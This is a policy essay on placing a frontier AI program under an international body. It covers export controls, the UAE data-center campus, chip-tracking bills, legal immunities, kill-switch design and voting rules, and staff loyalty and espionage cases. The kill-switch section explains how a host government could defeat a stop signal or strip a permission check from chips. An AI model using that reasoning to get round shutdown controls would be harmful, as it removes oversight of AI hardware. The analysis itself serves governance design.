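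The jet also relies on mission data files, which describe the radars and missiles it may meet in a region so that it can recognize them. An American unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces these files. Partners that wanted more control set up reprogramming laboratories there, one shared by Australia, Canada and Britain and another by Norway and Italy. Their specialists write files for their own fleets, but they work on an American base with American tools. An AI body could similarly offer its members a laboratory where they adapt a model to their own needs without taking the weights home.

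In March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, Europeans began to ask whether Washington could switch off their jets remotely. The F-35 program office replied that "there is no kill switch". Belgium's defense chief, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defense department said Switzerland could use its jets without anyone's consent, but acknowledged that they would depend on American data links and satellite navigation.

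Outsiders cannot fully check the denial that a kill switch exists while the source code is secret. But Washington hardly needs one, because it could stop supplying mission data, software updates and spare parts. The jets would still fly, but fewer of them each month, and they would be worse at recognizing new threats. This pressure works slowly, so it could help a supplier change a government's policy over a year but would do little to stop an attack planned for next week.

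### Turkey's removal

Turkey was one of the eight partners and planned to buy 100 jets. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system that American officials feared could collect information on how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 equipment arrived on July 12, 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the program five days later. Turkish pilots and mechanics training in the United States had to leave by the end of the month.

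Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, said Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected work on parts. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. Its first jets were finished but still at an American base for pilot training, and they never left. The US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for Turkey.

The removal was expensive for the United States too. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts, and Lord put the cost of moving that work at $500 million to $600 million. The program kept buying Turkish parts long after its March 2020 deadline.

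Washington could act so quickly because it still had custody of the jets. If they had been in Turkey, it could only have stopped supporting them. The case suggests that a member of an AI body is safest when its hardware is on its own soil and the other members need something it makes. Turkey made parts that the other F-35 partners needed, but it did not have the jets, and the United States was willing to pay to replace the parts.

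### The AUKUS exemption

The United States normally requires a license for each export of military technology, even to close allies. On September 1, 2024, a State Department rule exempted much of the country's defense trade with Britain and Australia, its partners in AUKUS. American officials expected the exemption to cover about 80 percent of the licensed commercial defense trade with the two countries.

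To use the exemption, an American company must register with the State Department, while a British or Australian company must become an "authorized user", which requires approval from both its own government and the US government. The technology must stay within the territory of the three countries. British and Australian employees who also hold another citizenship can generally take part if they have a clearance of "Secret" or above.

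Technologies on an excluded list still need licenses. The list includes long-range missile technology, ways of making equipment harder to detect, and measures that stop a buyer from taking a device apart to learn how it works. These last measures matter most for hardware abroad, since even the two allies with the best access do not automatically get the methods that stop them from learning how American equipment works.

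Congress had required the State Department to confirm first that both allies had export controls comparable to American ones. Britain could rely largely on existing law, including the National Security Act of 2023, and issued a general license for trade with Australia and the United States. Australia had to change its law more. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 created criminal offenses for passing controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, sending Australian technology from one foreign country to another, and providing some military services to foreigners. The first offense is essentially the American deemed-export rule. The law exempts citizens of about two dozen friendly countries, so it doesn't restrict sharing technology with a Canadian researcher in Melbourne, but sharing it with a Chinese or Indian colleague may require a permit.

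An international body that wanted a similar exemption might therefore have to ask its members to adopt laws that sort researchers by nationality, which would be awkward for an organization meant to employ people from all of those countries. It would also take time, since even the three friendly governments in AUKUS needed three years to arrange their exemption after announcing the pact in September 2021.

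### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates is the main test of whether the United States can place frontier computing power in another country and keep control of it. In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned 5 gigawatts of data centers, starting with 1 gigawatt, and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States.

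The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is the president's brother and the national security adviser, so the company is closely tied to the state. In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

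Very little of the campus exists. The first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the plan, were due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that this part was almost finished, quoting an executive of a state-owned AI company who said that work had never stopped. An opinion article that month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), described the progress as unclear and said everything beyond the first gigawatt was still on paper. The full campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country does now.

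War has since led the Emirates to reconsider the design. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and a third in Bahrain in March 2026, and in April the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were likely to replace most of the single campus with a network of smaller sites. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would hinder large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

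Control over the project is divided roughly like this:

| Part of the project | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Land, electricity and physical protection | The Emirates |
| Construction | G42, with its American and Japanese partners |
| Supply of advanced chips | The US Commerce Department, through licenses |
| OpenAI's models and access to them | OpenAI |

OpenAI sets out its conditions in a short paper on security for its projects with foreign governments. Nobody may access its models or information systems without its direct approval, and it will assess the risks before deploying each new model. It accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations, so a partner country could pay for a data center and still not get the best model. The Emirati government also claims authority over the data centers, including over the American companies that have remote access. Its cybersecurity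 chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November that data centers have to be secured "as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

### Licenses that expire

In July 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to send chips to the Emirates. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the rule, which lets three groups receive advanced chips without a license:

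- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. To keep the approval after that, they must either become American companies or apply for it again.

The approval is weaker than it looks. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a legal analysis, notes that the department changed the text of the regulation only for the less powerful of two classes of controlled chip. For the more powerful class, the department said only in the introduction that it would not enforce the license requirement against approved buyers. American rules still require a license to send these chips anywhere in the world, but the department chooses not to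 enforce this for most destinations. A future administration could start enforcing it without asking Congress, and every foreign site of an international body would then need licenses for new chips.

The body would not fit the Emirati rule either, because the final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. If forty member states used the chips at a site near Abu Dhabi, the department might have to approve all forty. If the Emirates broke their promises, Washington could let approvals lapse and stop new deliveries, repairs and software updates, but those steps would not bring back chips already running there.

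### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way to show that exported AI chips have not been diverted. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists the options as inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip.

The signal method usually works by timing a chip's reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The chip has to be online, but if it stops replying, inspectors have a reason to visit.

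The chip industry's American trade association called such requirements "potentially unfeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's CSET, assesses the practicality and cost of the methods and, according to Infobae, found signals to be the cheapest. Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

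*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, read the March version and found that it calls for "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Both points seem right, although the department could choose to make the inspections unannounced.

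The bill has moved quickly since a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore company that American prosecutors suspect of smuggling. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defense bill. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says the White House had added provisions to it on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

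Location checks would help an international body find stolen chips, but they would not show that a host had seized a data center, because the chips would still be in the right building. The bill also would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. If American officials issued those licenses, the United States could in effect switch off the body's machines in any country.

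### Using a chip from abroad

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for foreigners who use American technology over a network. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 to 22. As of March, it was in a Senate committee.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item from another location. It applies if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Controlled items include everything in the United States and American-made goods anywhere. A Brazilian researcher who logged in to the body's Nvidia chips in the Netherlands could need American permission, even though neither she nor the chips were in the United States. The bill leaves the details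 to the Commerce Department, which might apply the rule only to Chinese users or to certain kinds of training.

Existing American export law also affects how the body could store its weights. Since 2016, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad in properly encrypted form has not counted as an export, provided that it is not stored in a country under an American arms embargo. Giving a foreign person the means to read it does count. If the weights were controlled technology, founders could keep encrypted copies abroad without a license, but might need one to hand out shares of the key. No rule specifies whether a single share, which reveals nothing by itself, is a means of access. The exception does not cover classified information, so the weights of a secret program would have to be declassified first or transferred under a separate agreement.

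### When the machines stand in the United States

If the body put its data centers in the United States, where most of the chips are, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 might protect them. The Act makes the property of the organizations it covers immune from search and confiscation, and their archives inviolable. Lawyers could argue that model weights are archives, though no court seems to have considered it. The Act covers only organizations that the United States has joined and the president has designated, and the president may later limit or withdraw the protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act gives organizations only as much immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments have. That immunity is limited for commercial activity, which would include selling access to models.

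The United Nations has stronger protection. A 1946 convention protects its property from requisition, expropriation and any other interference. Its headquarters agreement commits American authorities to use their powers to ensure that its New York site gets electricity and other services on fair terms. A treaty for an AI body could copy both provisions.

Congress can still override a treaty in American courts by passing a later law. In 1987 it ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN to close, although the UN headquarters agreement protected it. A federal judge kept the mission open in 1988 because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to break the agreement.

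The president also has emergency powers that could reach the body's machines:

- **Freezing property.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block property in which foreign states or their nationals have an interest. The body would keep its title, but American engineers and suppliers could not legally deal with it. President Trump used this law in February 2025 to impose sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor then lost his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.
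- **Communications.** In a war or a threat of war, the president can close or take over communication facilities, which could include the links to a data center.
- **Electricity.** In a power emergency, the energy secretary can order changes in how utilities generate and deliver electricity.

American courts do limit such powers. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. But the ruling came almost eight weeks later, which would be a long time for a government to have sole control of the leading AI model. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, but that would not undo what it had done with the model in the meantime.

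A host country has physical control of the hardware on its soil, whatever the law says. Turkey showed this in July 2016, after a failed coup, when it cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week. The base reportedly holds American nuclear bombs, and the Americans there had to run it on generators. A frontier data center uses hundreds of megawatts, far more than an air base, and would be much harder to run on generators.

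Other countries can respond to a seizure if they hold something the host needs. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips, and European car makers warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Their legal authority over the headquarters was not enough to run the company without its Chinese operations.

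### Half the machines abroad

Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and would give the leaders of all nine access to kill switches. Like the divided key, this is meant to guard against an American takeover.

If the United States seized its half of the data centers, the other founders would still have the foreign half. The 1946 planners proposed balancing atomic plants among countries for the same reason, but they counted on a year's warning after a seizure, and a seized data center would not provide that. The halves would also be unequal in practice. If the other eight founders shared their half evenly, each would have about 6 percent of the total, and scattered chips are worse for training. The United States would keep its private data centers as well, which give it a large lead in computing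 power.

If the divided key gave Washington a veto over decryption, the other founders would have machines but no model to run on them after an American seizure. They would need a rule that removed the veto in that case, and an independent way to decide whether a seizure had taken place.

Forethought also lists things the other founders could withhold, such as the chips themselves and the Dutch lithography machines that chip factories need. Like the threat over F-35 parts, this could harm the country responsible for a seizure over several years, but the seized machines would keep working in the meantime.

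### What a kill switch would deter

A switch that sends a stop signal would be easy to defeat, because the host could disconnect the building from outside networks before its soldiers went in. A better design would let the chips run only while they kept receiving fresh permission signed by the founders, say once a day, so that cutting the network would stop them. The host's engineers could still try to remove the check, and nobody knows how long that would take them, since they would have the hardware in front of them and perhaps help from the American company that designed it.

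Such a switch would probably deter a government that needed the model immediately, or officials who acted without the full support of their state. It would do much less against a government that had already copied the weights and could run them on commercial chips, because the founders would shut down their own project while the host carried on elsewhere. The founders might also hesitate to use the switch if hospitals and power grids depended on the project's models, because the shutdown would then look like an attack.

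### A switch used in bad faith

Forethought's wording doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. Letting each founder do so gives the strongest protection against the host, but it also lets any one of those governments stop the whole project over an unrelated trade dispute, and the threat alone could win concessions. A host that feared a shutdown would also have a reason to seize the machines first and disable the switch.

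Suppose each of the nine founders had a 5 percent chance in any year of using the switch wrongly, whether through bad faith, a mistake or hackers. If they acted independently, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would depend on how many had to agree:

| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Other founders the United States must win over or intimidate to prevent a stop |
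|---|---|---|
| One | 37 percent | All eight |
| Two | 7 percent | Seven |
| Three | 0.8 percent | Six |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and three allies might join the same quarrel. Still, requiring three founders to agree to a stop would make wrongful stops much rarer, and the United States would have to win over almost as many governments. This seems better than giving each leader a switch.

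If the founders wanted a faster shutdown, the treaty could give each of them a switch that stops the machines for three days. The machines would then restart unless two more founders confirmed the stop. A founder that misused its switch could lose it for a few years. A short stop would do modest damage, since training could resume from the latest saved copy. A switch that erased the keys or destroyed chips would do much more, so using it should require more founders to agree.

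The treaty would also have to specify who could restart the machines after a confirmed stop. If restarting required the consent of six of the nine founders, any four could block it and make a short stop permanent. If it required only a simple majority of votes, the United States, with 52 percent, could restart the machines alone, even if the others had stopped them because of an American seizure.

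## Staff loyalty at the United Nations and in AI laboratories

Engineers would run the machines however the founders divided the keys and switches, and each engineer would be a citizen of some state. The United Nations has managed staff in that position since 1945. AI laboratories offer newer evidence about how researchers behave when they disagree with the people in charge.

### Article 100 and the American investigations

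Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions" from any government. Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. The rule covers how staff behave at work. It does not require them to give up their citizenship or specify who may investigate them before they are hired.

In 1949 the State Department and Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, secretly agreed that the department would tell him which American staff and applicants it considered communists. The department usually gave him no evidence. In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee began to question American staff in public and in private, and some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Abraham Feller, the UN's chief lawyer, killed himself that November while the investigations were under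 way.

Lie consulted three lawyers, an American, a Briton and a Belgian. They advised him that refusing to answer was a reason for dismissal, and he dismissed the staff who had refused. It was hard for him to resist because the United States paid more than a third of the UN's budget and Congress was threatening to cut that funding. He also let FBI agents work inside the headquarters building, where they took fingerprints.

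President Truman made the system formal on January 9, 1953, eleven days before he left office, and cited the three lawyers' advice as a justification (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10422*). The order's full title mentions only "making available" information to the Secretary-General (Office of the Federal Register, *Executive Order 10422*, 1953), but the order also set up investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. A loyalty board then gave its opinion on whether there was a reasonable doubt about each person's loyalty to the United States government. This was an odd test for UN staff, whose job is to take no instructions from that government.

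The board's opinions were advisory, so the Secretary-General still formally chose his staff, but an official who hired an American against the board's advice would have had to defend the choice to Congress.

### The tribunal and the World Court

About twenty of the dismissed employees appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, the organization's own court for staff disputes. In 1953 it ruled for eleven of them. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie, declined to take any of them back, so the tribunal awarded all eleven compensation, a total of about $179,000. Hammarskjöld also removed the FBI from UN headquarters.

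The United States argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay the awards. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which answered in July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse. The judges reasoned that the Assembly had created the tribunal that made the awards as a real court, and that its judgments bound the UN. Congress then resolved that no American money should go to the awards, and the UN paid them from a special fund financed by a levy on staff salaries.

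The staff won their legal case but received money instead of their jobs. An AI body would need a similar tribunal, and a fund for its awards that no single member could block. Even then, a member that paid half the budget could probably get its way on individual staff members. It would be more realistic to expose such pressure and attach consequences to it than to expect a rule to prevent it.

The Soviet Union, like the United States, ignored Article 100 of the UN Charter. Soviet staff usually came to the UN on loan from their ministries, expected to go back, and had to hand over part of their UN pay to their government. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who served as an under-secretary-general, later wrote that he had followed Moscow's orders in the job. He had also passed information to the CIA before he defected in 1978.

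### How the loyalty checks ended

The American loyalty checks lasted for more than thirty years and spread to other organizations. David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization, sued to avoid one. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, Breyer (1984) explained that the government ran the check under an agreement with the organization, which would not offer an American a job until it was done. The court ruled for Ozonoff because the loyalty test examined political beliefs and associations that the First Amendment protects. In *Memorandum and Order*, Troutman (1986) reviewed the order behind the checks and its loyalty board and also found the order unconstitutional. The checks then stopped.

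These rulings would help an AI body's American staff less than they helped Ozonoff, who wanted an ordinary public health job with no access to secrets. American courts give the government much more freedom when it vets people for classified work. But the rulings suggest that a check should cover risks to the body, such as hidden debts or regular contact with a foreign intelligence service, and not loyalty to one member's government, since forty members could each ask about loyalty to their own.

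### What AI staff have done together

A transfer would depend on whether the program's staff moved with it. Three recent episodes show how much power researchers have when they act together.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but the staff could have made the company worthless by leaving.

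An international body could end up in the same position as OpenAI's board, with a valid treaty but no engineers. However, the OpenAI staff had unusual advantages. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and it had the chips and the rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Many also stood to lose money, because the company had been arranging a sale of employee shares. Staff in a classified program could not take their work to a competitor without committing a crime, so their threat to leave together would be weaker, although any of them could still refuse to work. The OpenAI staff were also defending a leader they knew, whereas staff in a transferred program would be asked to work for a different set of countries.

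In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI nevertheless reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement, and several dozen OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but staff did not leave in large numbers.

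The letter failed to stop the deal probably because signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, and because the signers worked for competing companies with different leaders. It does show that many researchers dislike unrestricted military use of their models, and some of them might prefer an international body to a national one. But people with those views are also the least likely to have joined a classified program.

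In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the government to "deliberately pace" AI, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues only partly agreed with the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence that AI research is heading toward full automation, but they were less sure how dangerous that would be and were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks. They still wanted the government to prepare, including by developing ways to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other.

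By September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for regulation, and President Trump had rejected it at the United Nations, according to Mint. The staff may have influenced their employers, though the executives had their own reasons, and neither group persuaded the White House. Of the three episodes, the letter is the strongest evidence that some researchers would accept an institution with the power to slow their work. It is still weak evidence, because signing it committed nobody to a lower salary, a foreign posting or living under guard.

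### Two engineers

In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who had worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that he had allegedly worked in secret with two companies in China. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide that he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets to benefit China.

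The stolen material described the chips and software that run Google's AI data centers but did not include model weights. Thousands of pages of text take up a few megabytes, so limits on outgoing data would have delayed Ding by only seconds.

The allegations in the other case are unproven and still before a court. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors say he plugged an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive meeting room around September 28. OpenAI staff found it two days later. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint alleges that he had no permission to enter the room and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag.

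In October prosecutors also described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI project. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers responded that he had been a permanent resident since 2020, was about to become a citizen and was due to start parental leave. The lawyers said immigration rules required his wife to leave the country.

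The government's claims have since narrowed. Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin,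 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

A recorder in a leaders' meeting room seriously threatens a compartmentalized program, whatever the court decides. Only the directors discuss all the compartments at once, so one device could collect what no single engineer would know. An international body would hold more of these meetings than a company does, and delegates from every member would attend them.

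### Calls to screen foreign staff

The arrest strengthened demands to scrutinize foreigners in the laboratories. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, called them a national security threat. She argued that a spy can gain useful information without stealing a model, by learning what a company is working on and with whom. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. According to Asianet Newsable, he called state-sponsored espionage a reality but did not say that this case was an example. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than a business decision.

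In July, before the arrest, Just Security published a case for vetting people individually, and it still applies. Alfozan held a green card, so the June restriction on "foreign persons" would not have affected his access. A rule based on citizenship would have covered him only until he was naturalized, which his lawyers said would happen soon. The alleged conduct happened in a room he was not supposed to enter, and OpenAI caught it by searching the room.

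Two cases are also too few to show how risky foreigners are as a group. If half of a laboratory's engineers were foreign nationals, and they were as likely to offend as their American colleagues, there would be a one-in-four chance that both known offenders were foreign. Investigators also look hardest for foreign connections, and an American who takes secrets to a nearby company is more likely to be sued than arrested. Kremer's point about what a spy needs is still sound, and it applies to American staff too.

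### Pay and shares

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that the engineer, Alfozan, had a salary of $385,000 and received $2.2 million in equity when he joined in 2025. If the shares vested evenly over four years, as is common, he earned about $935,000 a year at the original share price. The UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, usually the American one, in which a cabinet secretary earns about $250,000.

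An international body could not hire engineers from AI laboratories on UN pay. It could offer higher salaries if it sold access to its models. It could also pay staff in shares, since Forethought's draft treaty would let individuals own shares in the project. But the project is partly meant to pause development when it becomes dangerous, and engineers with millions in its shares would have a reason to argue against pausing. Cash retention bonuses paid over several years would avoid this.

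Staff who came from a company would also have unvested shares in it. Many would refuse to move if they lost these shares, but letting them keep the shares would mean they profited when their former employer did well, even if that harmed the international body. The cleanest solution is probably for the government to buy the unvested shares at a price fixed before it announces the transfer. Forethought's proposal would avoid this problem by having companies hired to do the development, so the engineers would remain company employees. They would then owe the international body only what the companies had promised on their behalf.

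Shares give staff a reason to stay in their jobs but don't make them loyal. Prosecutors say Alfozan told his Saudi contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

### Oaths and clearances

New UN staff promise to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". Americans with clearances have signed a lifelong agreement with their government not to disclose its secrets. An American engineer who joined the international body and explained a training method to a Brazilian colleague might violate that agreement while keeping the staff promise, and could go to prison for it. Before the transfer, the host government would have to release each person in writing from the parts of the agreement that covered the program, and list the subjects that remained secret.

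Staff might also need two clearances, one from their own state for its old files and one from the international body. Each government could then remove its own nationals from their jobs by withdrawing their clearance. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have generally refused to review the reasons for such decisions. This arrangement would resemble the system of 1953, in which the United States investigated the loyalty of Americans working for the UN.

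A better rule would require national clearances only for the handover of the old files and end that requirement on a fixed date. After that date, the body's security office would decide who had access, using facts that national services reported to it.

### Leaving, and working elsewhere

Nobody could force the existing staff to work for the new body. A 1958 American law makes such a move easier for federal employees, who can transfer to an international organization for up to five years, with extensions possible, and then return to a job in their old agency with their pension rights intact. The law does not cover company staff, who would need the same guarantees in their contracts.

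Guaranteeing staff the right to return to their old employers would persuade more of them to move, but it conflicts with Article 100 of the UN Charter. An engineer who expects to go back to the Energy Department in three years has a reason to please it in the meantime, as the Soviet officials on loan to the UN had a reason to please Moscow. The international body could accept this conflict for the first few years, when it would most need people who knew the program, and then offer permanent posts to those who gave up the right to return.

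Rules for staff who leave would be harder to write. California, where most of the laboratories are, bans nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. For thirty months after leaving, former American intelligence staff generally may not do security work for a foreign government or for an organization funded mainly by foreign governments. The international body might count as such an organization, depending on who funded it, and some of the people it most needed would then require an exemption.

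The body could pay departing researchers to wait a year before taking another AI job. By then, much of what they knew about training models would be out of date, but they should never reveal how to get a model to help with a biological weapon.

The rules for departing staff should never prevent them from reporting wrongdoing, because the international body would depend on insiders to reveal hidden copies of the model weights. In 2024 OpenAI had to abandon agreements under which departing employees risked losing vested shares if they criticized the company.

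### Who would join and who would quit

Forethought expects an international project to recruit more easily than an American one. Foreign researchers might be nervous about helping the United States become wholly dominant, and their governments could threaten to ban them from working on an American project. The best American researchers might also be reluctant to join a government project. The staff letters of 2026 and the large foreign share of the laboratories' researchers give this some support.

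But Forethought compares two projects that do not exist yet. In a transfer, the American program already has staff who agreed to work in secret for their own government. Some presumably did so out of patriotism and might see the new body as a way of giving their work to rivals. Nearly all the rocket army commander's deputies in Ukraine refused to swear loyalty to Ukraine, but they were choosing between two nations, so AI engineers who could keep their homes and their children's schools would probably resist less. There seems to be no public survey of the engineers' views on this.

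Both claims could be true at once, because they are about different people. But a staffing gap could still open, because anyone who objected could resign on the day of the announcement, while foreign recruits would take months to vet and train. Compartmentalization would make the gap worse. In a hypothetical case where each person had a 30 percent chance of quitting, the chance of losing everyone who understood a system would be under 3 percent if three people understood it, but 30 percent if only one did. A secret program is likely to have many jobs that only one or two people understand.

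The government could reduce the loss by having a second person learn each of those jobs well before the transfer, which would mean relaxing its secrecy rules. It could also pay staff to remain for a year without taking an oath to the new body, so that those who objected could train their successors before leaving.
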